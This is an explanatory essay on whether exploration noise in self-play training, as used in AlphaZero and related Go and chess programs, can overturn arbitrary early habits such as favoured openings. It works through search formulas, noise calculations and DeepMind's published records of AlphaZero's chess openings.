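# Can random exploration in self-play undo an arbitrary early choice?

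## The two positions and the terms they need

Self-play trains an artificial intelligence system on experience it generates by playing against or alongside copies of itself. The definition in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes past versions of the system among these copies. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that combine neural networks with look-ahead search, notes that the term has no standard definition and that some researchers use it even for a single-player program that tries to beat its own record.

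Self-play needs no records of human games, and the learner's opponent improves as the learner does. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone.

A system that learns from its own games also risks favouring some option early in training for no good reason and playing it more often, so that its later training data contains few examples of the alternatives. Here, "early consensus" means this pattern. Some people think random choices during training are enough to undo a bad early consensus, and they cite AlphaZero, which arrived at the main chess openings without seeing a human game. Others reply that exploration works unusually well in chess, and that elsewhere an early consensus persists.

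### Two drivers on a narrow road

In a simple game, two copies of one learner meet head-on thousands of times on a narrow road. Each copy steers to its own left or its own right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and each scores 1. If they choose differently, they collide and each scores 0.

A learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose among its options, usually a set of probabilities. In the road example, the policy is a single number, the probability *q* of steering left. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which nobody tells the learner what to do and it has to discover which actions bring the most reward over time (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023, *Diversifying AI*). The road example has an outside reward, meaning a score that the rules or a checker fix regardless of what the learners agree on. Chess has one too: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1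 for a loss.

Training starts with *q*, the probability of steering left, at one half. Against a partner with the same policy, steering left scores *q* on average and steering right scores 1 − *q*, so neither side is better at first. Then a few lucky passes on the left raise *q* to 0.52. Steering left now scores 0.52 on average and steering right 0.48, so learning raises *q* further. Because both copies share the policy, the gap grows with each update until both almost always steer left. With other random draws, they would have ended up steering right. Programmers fix those draws with a number called the seed, so comparing runs that differ only in seed shows which outcomes depend on chance.

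Keeping left is now a convention that works for each driver because the other follows it too. It is also an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, write that standard self-play in cooperative games converges to arbitrary conventions of this kind. In their example, two copies of an agent learn to run a kitchen together and settle on handing over onions from the right. A human partner who brings onions from the left may get no sensible response, because that situation never came up in training.

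Exploration means choosing options during training that the current policy does not rate best, to learn about them. If each driver's policy is to steer left, but it ignores that policy on one trip in ten and flips a coin instead, it steers right on 5 trips in 100. Its partner does the same, so steering right earns 0.05 on average, while steering left earns 0.95. Each driver correctly learns that the left is better for a driver deciding alone, so both stay on the left. Neither is worse off for this, since a pair of drivers on the right would score exactly the same.

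### The optimistic argument

Neither position has a single author. People have asserted pieces of both in interviews, papers and forum threads, and the premises are a reconstruction. The optimist's run as follows:

1. Random choice during training gives every option some trials.
2. A better option scores better than the habitual one when the system tries it.
3. Learning raises the probability of whatever scores better.

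Conclusion: a worse early consensus cannot last, given enough training.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the number of games. In ten million training games, an opening move with a one-in-a-thousand chance still comes up about ten thousand times, which ought to be enough for a real advantage to show.

There is also theory behind it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and both see the whole position. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are worth the same, so two players cannot get stuck at an inferior one, as two drivers can. The overview adds that in other games, including poker, self-play can cycle instead of converging. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) is similarly cautious. It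 calls the idea that constant improvement must end in the best policy appealing, but puts a question mark after it. A policy that improves against its latest opponent may not improve against all opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always switches to the throw that beats the last one keeps cycling through the same three throws.

Practical experience gives the optimist some support. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits several forms of exploration with helping to keep training stable in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go. It also credits small learning steps, a very large number of games and a good deal of tuning. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes how AlphaZero's early preferences among moves in the same position change during training.

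Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, gave the shortest public statement of the view in Quartz's *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* (2018), an article about programs that played the team video game Dota 2: "As long as the AI can explore, it will learn, given enough time." Brockman was explaining why a simple method had gone further than his colleagues expected, and he did not mention arbitrary early habits. His remark covers them only by implication, since if exploring is enough to learn whatever is worth learning, it is enough to learn that a habit was a mistake. OpenAI (2018) was more guarded in its own announcement on the same day. It said that existing algorithms do better than researchers had assumed when they run at sufficient scale "and with a reasonable way of exploring", so its claim depends on what counts as reasonable. It also conceded that exploring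 so large a space of combinations efficiently is not easy.

### The sceptical argument

The sceptic's premises are these:

1. Most training data come from the system's current habits.
2. The rare trials of other options get their scores from play and predictions that those habits shaped.
3. Some options pay only if the other players switch too.

Conclusion: an early consensus can survive exploration, either for good or for longer than anyone trains.

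Few people would dispute the first premise. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, note that AlphaZero has a perfect model of the rules but cannot feasibly visit every position, so it trains on the positions that its own games reach. A GitHub discussion, *If alpha zero compete with a TicTacToe beginner*, describes the problem in a simpler game. One participant expected an AlphaZero-style program for noughts and crosses to open in the centre every time after a few rounds of training. Because the program stores only a limited number of recent games, the early, varied ones would drop out, and the network might no longer respond well to a beginner who opens in the corner. Another participant suggested the optimist's remedy, adding a little noise to the first few moves. Someone guessed in a third comment that the problem would not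 arise in chess or Go.

The second premise is harder to notice and more damaging. A random move does not come with the skill to follow it up. Suppose a chess program randomly plays a good opening that it otherwise never plays. It has hardly practised the resulting positions, so the result of the game reflects that lack of practice as well as the merit of the opening. An optimist can answer that the opponent is a copy and just as unpractised, but the two handicaps need not cancel. An opening that depends on a long and precise continuation loses more of its value when played unskilfully than one that is easy to play.

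If the continuation itself consists of moves to which the policy gives a low probability, exploration has to pick them all in a row. Three moves with a 5 per cent chance each come up together once in 8,000 attempts on average, and six such moves once in 64 million. AlphaZero reduces this problem by searching ahead before it moves. The search relies on a value estimate, which is the network's prediction of the final result from a position, learned from earlier games. According to Trudeau and Bowling, the search improves the policy as long as those estimates are accurate enough.

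The road example also illustrates the third premise if the right-hand lanes are resurfaced, so that two drivers who both keep right now score 2. A lone driver who tries the right at random earns 0.10 on average, still far below the 0.95 on the left. More trials of the same kind would only confirm that average.

The optimist makes the stronger claim, that a bad consensus cannot last, so one well-documented case of a lasting one counts against the argument as stated. The sceptic says only that a bad consensus can last, which no list of successes refutes. But the optimist's claim is about what happens given "enough time", and any finite run may simply have stopped too soon. Zahavy and colleagues partly support both sides. They write that a program such as AlphaZero can in principle solve chess by trial and error, but that in practice the game is too large. The program instead ends at one particular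 solution, hopefully a near-optimal one, which depends on its limits of memory, computing power and training experience. At practical scale, then, the dispute is about how bad the remaining habits are.

### Two exchanges about AlphaZero and its relatives

Public discussion has come close to this dispute but has not addressed it directly. In December 2017, days after DeepMind's first paper on AlphaZero, a reader, Mrityunjoy Panday, commented under the blog post *Truth From Zero* (2017) that the paper showed a single training run. He argued that one run cannot show that the program has avoided a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. The writer gwern replied about match play instead. He took the program's search there to be deterministic, so that restarting a match would show nothing unless someone added noise. Panday wrote back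 that he had meant training, where the network starts from random weights, and that he wondered whether several runs would take different courses. That branch of the discussion ended without an answer. Panday was asking for the right test, since only repeated runs can separate the effects of the game itself from those of chance.

A few weeks later, in January 2018, Go players took the question further in *Leela Zero Stuck*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19. Uberdude reported there that Leela Zero, a program that learned Go by self-play, was misreading ladders. A ladder is a chase in which one side threatens capture move after move across the board. Bill Spight proposed mutual blindness, in which neither copy of the program can tell whether a ladder works, so neither plays it out and the program never learns. A poster named moha replied with a version of the optimistic argument, that the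 losing side has reason to play the ladder out as a gamble. Another, kwhyte, thought that short stretches of a ladder would turn up by chance but that the long ones, which cause the trouble, need "a lot of coincidence".

Leela Zero tended to invade the corner early at its 3-3 point, as AlphaGo did. Uberdude then asked whether both programs had discovered a truth about Go or whether programs of this type get stuck playing the move. Later in *Leela Zero Stuck*, Yakago pointed out that the network learns the worth of each move from games with limited look-ahead and added noise, so it learns what works between two "pseudo drunk" players. A move that promises safe territory might look better in such games than it is. One reply allowed that the early invasion could be a bias that no human was strong enough to expose, but held that the strongest player available was still the best judge.

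None of the posters offered an experiment. The last reply infers from a system's strength that its habits are sound, as arguments for the optimistic case often do. That inference is weak because a player can beat everyone alive while keeping a bad habit that nobody punishes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) relays the same distinction from the researchers Zhou and Riis, who argue that AlphaZero-style programs may become champions without becoming experts, especially in games where perfect strategy depends on a structure that self-play seldom reveals.

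### Three situations

Part of the disagreement comes from running together three situations in which an early choice persists.

**The options are equally good.** On the original road, left and right give the same reward, so sticking with either is not a failure. Similarly, perfect play in noughts and crosses leads to a draw from both the centre and the corner. The habit of opening in the centre loses nothing by itself, though it may leave the program unprepared for an opponent who opens elsewhere. A difference between seeds is therefore not enough to prove that exploration failed, because that also requires evidence that one of the outcomes was worse.

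**One option is worse under an outside reward, and a player can do better by changing alone.** An inferior chess opening is the standard example. The rules decide who won, and a player who learns the better opening gains from it at once, without the opponent's cooperation. The optimistic argument fits this case best, and the sceptic's third premise does not apply. The first two still do, since the better opening may be too rare in the training games, or too badly played when it comes up.

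**Everyone follows a worse convention.** The resurfaced road is the example. Here the score also comes from outside, since the drivers' opinions don't determine whether they have collided, but players gain only if they switch together. An accurate trial by one player alone therefore favours the worse option. In the extreme case, learners are rewarded for agreement itself, so no outside score can show that the agreement is wrong.

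### Three questions for every case

Whether exploration undid an early choice, or could have, depends on three questions of fact, which match the optimist's premises one by one.

1. Was the better option tried?
2. Did the trial reveal its worth?
3. Did learning follow?

The first is a matter of counting how often the whole option is tried. If the better option is a plan of twenty moves, a game that contains only the first move is not a trial of it. Developers can also raise the count by means other than random moves. Trudeau and Bowling started training games from varied positions, and their program learned more from the same amount of training than standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and in Go on a small board. This is evidence that the standard method explores too narrowly to learn efficiently, but it doesn't show whether that method would have caught up with more training. *Regret-Guided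 Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) argues for choosing those starting positions by how much the system can learn from them.

Trying an option shows its worth only if the score reflects what a player or group that had mastered it would earn. The score will not reflect this if the player has not practised the follow-up, if its partners have not switched to the option too, or if the reward does not register the loss. A 2023 Quanta Magazine article on diversity in chess programs makes the general point that a system that does not recognise a failure may keep doing what it has already done.

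Even when a random trial reveals a good move, the policy may not learn to play it. One good result among thousands of ordinary games may change the policy too little to produce a second, or may drop out of the stored data before it has much effect. In AlphaZero, as Zahavy and colleagues describe, the network learns its move probabilities from the search that precedes each move. The result of the game trains the value estimate. A surprising win therefore makes a move more likely only after it has changed the value estimates enough for the search to prefer that move.

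More randomness directly helps only with the first question, and it can hurt with the second. Trudeau and Bowling describe this trade-off in AlphaZero, where noise makes the training positions more varied but also weakens the play from which the network learns its values. In the road example, randomness has the opposite effect. If both drivers flipped coins on every trip, each would find the other on the right half the time. Trying the resurfaced right side would then earn 1 on average, against 0.5 for the left, revealing the better convention.

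## How AlphaZero adds randomness to its training games

AlphaZero adds randomness at two points when choosing each move in a training game. Before running a tree search through possible continuations, it mixes random noise into its move probabilities. After the search, it picks a move at random, with probabilities that depend on the search results. Whether an unusual move is tested fairly depends more on the search than on either random step.

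### One move of a training game

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017), the first paper on AlphaZero, describes one neural network with two outputs. For any position, the network returns a probability for each legal move, called the prior, and an estimate of the position's value. Training begins with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

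The program then runs 800 simulations from the current position, the root of the search tree. Each simulation follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the estimate to the running average of every move on the path. At each step down, the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

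score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through this move, and P is the move's prior. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, and n is the number of those that then took this move (its visits). The second term is a bonus, weighted by c, that grows with the prior and shrinks with visits. The search therefore visits a move with a high prior early, but keeps visiting it only if its values are good. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives the same rule for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero.

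Before the first simulation, the program alters the priors at the root, and only there:

P = 0.75 × p + 0.25 × d

Here p is the network's own probability for the move and d is the move's share of Dirichlet noise, a set of random weights that sum to one. The parameter α controls how evenly the weights are spread. Weiner, Montañez and colleagues explain in *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero* that a large α makes the weights nearly equal, α = 1 makes every way of dividing the total equally likely, and a very small α puts most of the weight on one move.

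Silver and colleagues set α to 0.3 in chess, 0.15 in shogi and 0.03 in Go, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves. Weiner and colleagues give those numbers as about 35, 80 and 250, so α times the number of moves is roughly 10 in each game. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), the Othello program Olivaw sets α to 10 divided by the number of legal moves, capped at 1. The cap keeps the noise uneven, which tends to favour one move, so the program explores that move's continuation in depth.

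After the last simulation, the program picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its visits. A move with 80 of the 800 visits has a 10% chance of being played. The opponent then does the same from the new position with fresh noise, and this continues until the game ends. The program doesn't pick moves at random this way in matches, where the 2017 version played the most-visited move.

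For every position the program stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and the result of the game, z. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate v. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the visit shares. The third penalizes large network weights θ, and k sets the strength of the penalty. The network thus learns to predict how the search will distribute its visits among moves, and the next search starts from that prediction.

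AlphaZero also uses each new version of the network to generate training games immediately. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, did so only after the new version had won 55 per cent of its games against the previous best. Without that check, a newly learned preference reaches the training games sooner, whether or not it is sound.

### What the pseudocode adds

DeepMind released pseudocode with the full AlphaZero paper in 2018, and erenon (2018), in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, put a copy on GitHub. Its constants match those that a member of the AlphaZero team pasted into a forum thread, in an exchange among IanO, jp and matthewlai (2018), in *Alphazero news*. The 25 per cent share of noise is there, and so is the formula for c:

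c = 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)

Over the 800 simulations of a training search, c rises only from 1.25 to 1.29. The growth matters in match play, where searches are much longer. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) reports that the program, which then used a constant c, usually stuck to one move in long searches and never switched. It is unclear why DeepMind chose these numbers. *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), a set of lecture slides from the Prague institute ÚFAL, notes that the AlphaZero paper gives no experiments to support them.

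The pseudocode differs from the 2017 description in some details that affect exploration, including how long the program chooses moves at random. In the 2017 paper, the program draws moves in proportion to their visits, with no stated limit, but in the pseudocode it does this only for the first 30 plies (15 moves by each side) and then plays the most-visited move. The team member confirmed the limit when a Leela developer asked about it (matthewlai, 2018, *Alphazero news*).

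He called the method softmax sampling with a temperature of 1. Taken literally, that would weight each move by the exponential of its visit count, and a move 100 visits behind the leader would have practically no chance. The pseudocode leaves the sampling function blank. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) instead raises each visit count to the power of one over the temperature, so at a temperature of 1 each move's probability is proportional to its visit count. The calculations below use this version, which matches the wording of the 2017 paper.

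Leela's developers had followed the 2017 wording and randomised moves throughout each game. They suspected that this had distorted the value estimates. When either side may blunder at random at any point, a drawn position offers real winning chances, and Leela rated such positions too highly. The developers hoped that stopping the randomness after 15 moves would improve its endgames.

The pseudocode also gives a value of zero to any move that the search has not tried. matthewlai wrote that all of AlphaZero's values run from 0 to 1, and on that scale zero is a loss, whereas on the 2017 paper's scale of −1 to 1 it is a draw. Leela Chess Zero's developers also read the code as treating an untried move as lost, though "with very little confidence". The search therefore tries such a move for the first time only if the move's bonus is large enough.

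The pseudocode draws a separate random number for each move but omits the last step in generating Dirichlet noise, which is to divide each number by the total. With 20 legal moves, that total averages 6, so the noise would be about six times as strong as the paper implies. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), DeepMind's code for a later program, draws proper Dirichlet noise. The omission was therefore probably a slip in the pseudocode, but we can't tell from these files which version trained AlphaZero.

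### A move whose prior has fallen to zero

Suppose the network has settled on one move in a chess position with 20 legal moves, such as the starting position. The position is level, so that move has a value of 0.5. A second move has a prior of zero, and the positions after it have an estimated value of 0.4. We can ignore the other 18 moves.

The noise gives each move a weight of 0.05 on average. The second move's prior in the search is only a quarter of that, 0.0125. By the end of 800 simulations, c × √N is about 36.5, so the move's bonus is 0.456 / (1 + n), where n is its number of visits. The favourite, with nearly all the visits, has a bonus of about 0.035. Once the search has tried the second move, it returns to it as long as the move's bonus exceeds the gap of 0.1 plus the favourite's bonus, which holds until the second move has 3 visits.

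Because untried moves carry a handicap, the second move gets its first visit only if its bonus alone exceeds the favourite's total of 0.535. With average noise the bonus is only 0.456, so if the noise were the same every time, the search would never try the move. But with α at 0.3, the noise is very uneven. A given move draws less than 0.014 half the time, and about one time in four it draws more than 0.059, which is enough for a first visit and usually for several more. Averaged over all draws, the second move still gets roughly 3 visits in 800.

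With three visits in 800, the move has a 0.4 per cent chance of being drawn. All 44 million chess training games that Silver and colleagues report begin from the starting position, so the program would play a neglected first move in about 165,000 of them. The network trains on the latest million games, and about 3,750 of those would contain the move. These visits also enter the training targets, so the network learns to give the move a prior of a few tenths of a per cent rather than leaving it at zero.

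These are averages, and a single search can differ greatly from them. The table shows how many of the 800 visits the second move gets for three amounts of noise and three value estimates.

| Noise drawn for the move | Looks 0.4 worse | Looks 0.1 worse | Looks 0.1 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (the average) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 13 | about 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 33 | about 545 |

The random draw for a given move is above 0.2 about 6 times in 100, and above 0.5 about 3 times in 1,000. With a draw of 0.5, a move that looks slightly worse gets 33 visits, which gives it a 4 per cent chance of being played. If its estimated value is very low, it gets only 10 visits with the same draw.

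Of these calculations, those in the right-hand column most strongly support the view that random exploration can undo an early choice. When the value estimate favours the neglected move, the noise only has to cause a first visit. The search then gives the move about two-thirds of its visits, and the network immediately trains towards that share, without needing thousands of lucky wins. Random noise and search can therefore correct a bad prior quickly if the network's value estimates are sound.

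An early report from the Leela project fits this pattern. In *Missing Mates*, jkiliani (2018) wrote that tests had confirmed that noise could lead the program to a checkmate in one move that its network had missed, and he expected the network to learn to recognise such positions eventually. Checkmate is an unusually easy case, though, because the rules end the game and fix the score. The search needs no value estimate, so a single visit gives the move's exact value.

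### Several unlikely moves in a row

Now suppose the better option is a plan that needs four particular moves by the same side. Each move is as neglected as the one in the example, and each looks 0.1 worse until the plan is complete. The chance of drawing all four is 0.00375 to the fourth power, or about one in 5 billion, so the plan would come up about 0.01 times in 44 million games. The stronger noise of the literal pseudocode would multiply each move's chance by about six and the whole plan's by about 1,300, but the plan would still come up in only about ten games, scattered throughout training.

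Looking ahead doesn't help AlphaZero find the plan, because it adds noise only at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, a move with a prior of zero has a bonus of zero and, while untried, a value of zero, so the search passes it over. The program would have to play the plan's first move without having searched the later moves that make it worthwhile, and the fresh noise at its next turn would also have to favor the right move by chance.

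A better value estimate could reduce the luck needed to find the whole plan. Two of its four moves would come up in a row in about 600 games. If the network learned from those games that the half-finished plan was promising, the search would start to prefer the moves leading to it. But the network will learn this only if the side with the half-finished plan does better than expected, and that side may well not, since it hardly ever finds the other two moves.

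After the 30-ply limit, AlphaZero always plays the move with the most visits, so a move favoured by noise is played only if it receives more visits than any other. Trudeau and Bowling list this among the weaknesses of AlphaZero's exploration because it leaves positions late in the game less explored than those near the start.

### How the search can misjudge a trial

Noise leads the search to examine a move, and the value estimates then determine how much further the search explores it. *BRExIt* (2022), a study of programs that model their opponents, explains that in a search of many hundreds of simulations, evaluations from deeper in the tree eventually outweigh the noise. The study's own program was limited to 50 simulations per move, which was too few for this to happen. The noise would have made the resulting policy too random, so the developers turned it off.

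So the quality of the trial depends on the estimates, which are likely to be least accurate where the program seldom plays. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel in a large subtree, because the search averages over many positions. But a neglected move with 3 visits has a subtree of only three positions. If the estimate for the first is far too low, the other two can do little to offset it, and the low average keeps the search from returning to the move.

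Averaging also works only if the errors point in different directions. If a network misjudges most positions of a certain type in the same way, further visits will repeat the mistake. The Go players in the previous section suspected that this happened with ladders. David Wu changed the search in his Go program KataGo partly for this reason. According to Weiner and colleagues, he made the search favour moves that carry noise more strongly, so that it could more easily overcome a value that was wrongly low.

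The length of the search also matters, because the bonus of an untried move grows with √N. In the example, with a noise weight of 0.2, the move gets its first visit after about 90 simulations, but with a weight of 0.06 it is first visited only near the end of the 800. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that Leela ends a training search once further visits barely change how the visits are distributed. This saves computing time when the outcome seems settled, as it does under an early consensus, but it can also end the search before a neglected move has had its first visit.

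### Experiments with the noise parameter

Weiner and colleagues tested how much the unevenness of the noise matters. They began with an artificial game, a tree in which each end point had a 5 per cent chance of holding a reward. The searcher could explore up to 200 positions, and at each branching it chose a move using random weights whose evenness depended on α. As the number of moves at each step and the depth of the reward increased, the best α became smaller and the range of values that worked became narrower. Very even weights spread the search too thinly to reach deep positions.

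They then trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four, with ten networks for each of ten values of α from 0.01 to 100. Training was short, with 200 learning steps of 50 games each and only 40 simulations per move. In a round-robin tournament, the best settings won about 45 per cent of their games, compared with 32 per cent for α = 100, where the noise is practically even. Many of the other games were draws.

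In a follow-up, the researchers trained ten networks for four times as long, five with α = 0.7 and five with α = 100. The α = 0.7 networks won 45 per cent of their games against the others, lost 12 per cent and drew the rest, so their advantage did not fade over this longer training. But five networks per setting is a small sample, and the researchers say the main experiment would need more tests to produce statistically significant results.

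All these programs used the same total amount of noise, and only its distribution differed. In the worked example, perfectly even noise would never have led the search to try the neglected chess move, while uneven noise did so about one time in four. Whether this explains the Connect Four result depends on how the study's program scored untried moves. The study supports uneven noise as a better way to explore than even noise. But it had no group without noise and measured only playing strength, so it doesn't show whether any network learned a bad opening habit and then lost it.

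DeepMind later reduced the share of noise from 25 per cent to 10 in the code for Stochastic MuZero, which was written for games that involve chance. For backgammon, the code sets α to one over the square root of the number of legal moves, and the program draws its moves in proportion to visits throughout training. For the number puzzle *2048*, the draw becomes less random in stages and stops after 300,000 of 20 million training steps. These games may need less added randomness because dice and random tiles produce varied positions whichever moves the program chooses, a source of variety that chess lacks.

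### Gumbel AlphaZero

Danihelka, Guez, Schrittwieser and Silver (2022) replaced the noise with a different kind of sampling in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. They were concerned that AlphaZero's search can make the policy worse when it leaves some root moves unvisited. Suppose three moves have priors of 60, 25 and 15 per cent, and only the third wins. A player who picks moves at random according to the priors wins 15 per cent of the time. If a very short search visits only the first two moves, the third move's visit share is zero, and a network that learns from the visit shares stops winning.

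Gumbel AlphaZero adds a random number to the logarithm of each move's prior and keeps the *m* moves with the highest sums. Because the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this is the same as drawing *m* moves from the prior without replacement. The program divides its simulations among these moves in rounds and drops the weaker half after each round. Finally, it adds to each move's sum a term that increases with the value the search found for that move, and plays the move with the highest total.

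If the values are correct, this choice gives an average result at least as good as the prior's. Without the value term, the move with the highest sum is an ordinary draw from the prior. If adding the value term changes the choice, the new move had a lower sum without that term, so it must have a higher value. The chosen move is therefore never worse than the ordinary draw would have been.

In experiments, Gumbel AlphaZero and a related program matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari video games, and did much better than earlier programs when the search had few simulations. The benefit for a neglected move depends on how many legal moves the game offers. With *m* = 16 and 20 legal moves, the search examines most of the neglected moves every time, as long as their priors are not exactly zero. In Go, with about 250 legal moves, the same setting leaves most of them out. The guarantee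 also assumes correct values, which are in doubt for moves that the program hardly ever plays.

### Starting games from stored positions

AlphaZero controls the randomness in its training games with three settings: the share of noise, the temperature, and the number of moves it picks at random. Go-Exploit, which Trudeau and Bowling tested in Connect Four and Go, keeps an archive of positions and starts many of its training games from one of them, so it does not depend on a series of lucky draws from the first move. Because these starting points provide variety, Go-Exploit can play the games with less randomness, which should give the value estimate more reliable results to learn from.

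The four-move plan comes up once in 5 billion games that start from the opening position. If the archive contains the position after the first two moves, a game that starts there needs only the other two, and the odds improve to about one in 71,000. The network can also learn the value of late positions first and work backwards to earlier ones.

However, the position has to get into the archive, and the program has to pick it often enough. In the example, the position after two neglected moves arises in only about 600 of 44 million games, so a program that picks evenly from everything it has stored would seldom start there. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* addresses this through its choice of starting positions, but the method still needs some sign that a position is worth revisiting. If the program misjudges a position, that sign may not appear until a game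 from there ends in an unexpected result.

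## What happened to AlphaZero's chess openings

People who think random exploration can undo an arbitrary early choice usually cite AlphaZero's chess openings as their best evidence. DeepMind has published two records of these openings. For the first, researchers counted how often well-known openings appeared in the 2017 training games. For the second, they retrained the program several times and tracked the network's move probabilities throughout each run.

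In chess notation, 1. e4 means that White's first move puts a pawn on e4, and 1...e5 means that Black replies by putting a pawn on e5. A capital letter stands for a piece, so 2. Nf3 moves a knight to f3 and 3. Bb5 moves a bishop to b5.

### Twelve openings that people play

Silver and colleagues plotted the share of AlphaZero's games, over the course of training, that used each of the twelve openings people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database. All twelve appeared, and the researchers write that AlphaZero played each one frequently. Google DeepMind (2018) later said that AlphaZero played common human openings in general during training, and that it used human ideas about king safety and pawn structure.

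Some of the twelve are much harder to find by random play than others. The English Opening is a single move, 1. c4, which would start one random game in twenty. The Ruy Lopez, in the version counted here, takes six moves: 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6. With about 25 legal moves at each turn, random play would produce that sequence once in about 244 million games, and AlphaZero's whole training run had 44 million. The program therefore almost certainly didn't find the full sequence by chance and learn to repeat it, so it must have learned the moves one or two at a time, each good enough to keep before it had learned the next. Most opening moves are useful on their own in this way. Playing 1. e4 frees the queen and a bishop whatever happens next, whereas the four-move plan in the previous section gave no benefit until it was complete.

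The openings on the list were chosen for their popularity with human players, so the result can show that AlphaZero found what people had found, but not whether both missed something. The training games would be more informative. In an article by the grandmaster Illescas (2018), the scientist Diego Rasskin Gutman wished DeepMind would release them all, starting with the random ones, to show how the program learned to tell good play from bad.

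The plots also show reversals, which matter more to this dispute than the discoveries. AlphaZero favoured the French Defence (1. e4 e6 2. d4 d5) early on, but about two hours into a nine-hour run, the opening's share of games dropped to almost nothing. The Caro-Kann Defence (1. e4 c6) also became more common and then declined.

Silver and colleagues also had the trained program play 100 games from each opening against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. The results do not clearly show whether AlphaZero had discovered that the French and the Caro-Kann are bad defences. Playing Black, it scored 54 per cent from the French and 53 per cent from the Caro-Kann, slightly above its average of 52 per cent with Black across the twelve openings. It lost none of its 50 games with the French. Playing White against the French, however, it scored 89 per cent, compared with an average of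 70. If White does that well, a program that plays itself has good reason to stop choosing the French as Black. But Stockfish was handicapped. Illescas reports complaints that it had no opening book and had to spend exactly one minute on every move, and he thinks this caused it to make elementary mistakes in some openings.

How often a whole opening appears also depends on both players' choices. A game counts as a French Defence only if White starts with 1. e4. If White comes to prefer 1. d4, the French and the Caro-Kann both become rarer, even if Black is still as likely to choose them against 1. e4. The plots alone therefore can't show whether Black's preferences changed or White's did.

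### From twenty equal moves to a few

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* avoids this problem by tracking the network's own move probabilities. The researchers trained the program from different seeds, for a million steps each time, and recorded these probabilities without any search.

The prior starts by giving each of White's 20 first moves a probability of about 5 per cent, and it stays roughly even for 25,000 steps. Then 1. e4 and 1. d4 come to dominate within about 30,000 steps. The main rise of 1. e4 takes 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of training. Black's replies to 1. e4 change at the same time, and the combined probability of four of them (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) rises from 20 to 80 per cent. By about step 60,000 the program has a recognisable set of openings, which it refines for the rest of training.

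The delay probably has to do with how well the network knows the value of the pieces. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, it learns their rough value between steps 10,000 and 30,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, looked at games between versions from steps 16,000 and 32,000. He found that the earlier version often misjudged exchanges and lost because of it. As long as blunders like these decide games, the first move has little effect on the result. The researchers rule out the program's initial batch of random games as the cause of the delay, because training uses up that batch in fewer than 250 steps.

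The search rule from the previous section helps to explain why, during those 25,000 steps, the network didn't settle on a first move by luck, the way the two drivers settled on one side of the road. If luck raises one move's prior from 5 to 10 per cent while all 20 moves still look equally good, the search divides its visits in proportion to the priors, after mixing in the noise. The move gets 8.75 per cent of the visits on average, and the network trains towards that lower figure, so the move's lead shrinks.

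Driving on the left works better when more people do it, but a chess move doesn't get stronger just because it is popular. In this early period, randomness worked as the optimist says it does, by keeping the program from settling on an opening before it could judge which ones were good.

The researchers measure the later narrowing by entropy, which is higher the more evenly a policy spreads its choices. An even choice among the 20 possible first moves has an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million steps, the first-move prior had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three runs, about as varied as an even choice among seven or eight moves. Some of this remaining variety comes from the noise and random move choice in the training games.

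The study includes one clear reversal. After 1. e4 e5, the network quickly began to favor both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3. It then dropped 2. d4 almost as quickly, and 2. Nf3 became the standard move.

### Do the dropped openings count as a broken consensus?

AlphaZero began with no convention, so most of this record shows it choosing among openings it was already trying. The optimist makes a stronger claim, that a program will abandon a worse option even after settling on it. Only the openings AlphaZero dropped are relevant to that claim, and they are fairly weak examples.

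The program began playing 2. d4 more often at the same time as 2. Nf3, the move that later replaced it, so the training games always contained plenty of both. Something similar may be true of the French Defence, if Black was still playing other replies to 1. e4 while the French was popular. In both cases, the program would have tried the better option thousands of times even without exploration noise. A much harder test would start from a network that plays 2. d4 nearly every time and gives 2. Nf3 a prior close to zero.

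The reversals that did happen also can't all be attributed to noise. White may have learned to punish the French, and once Black's value estimates reflected the losses, the search could have shifted visits to the alternatives even without noise. Separating these causes would require matching runs without noise, which neither paper reports.

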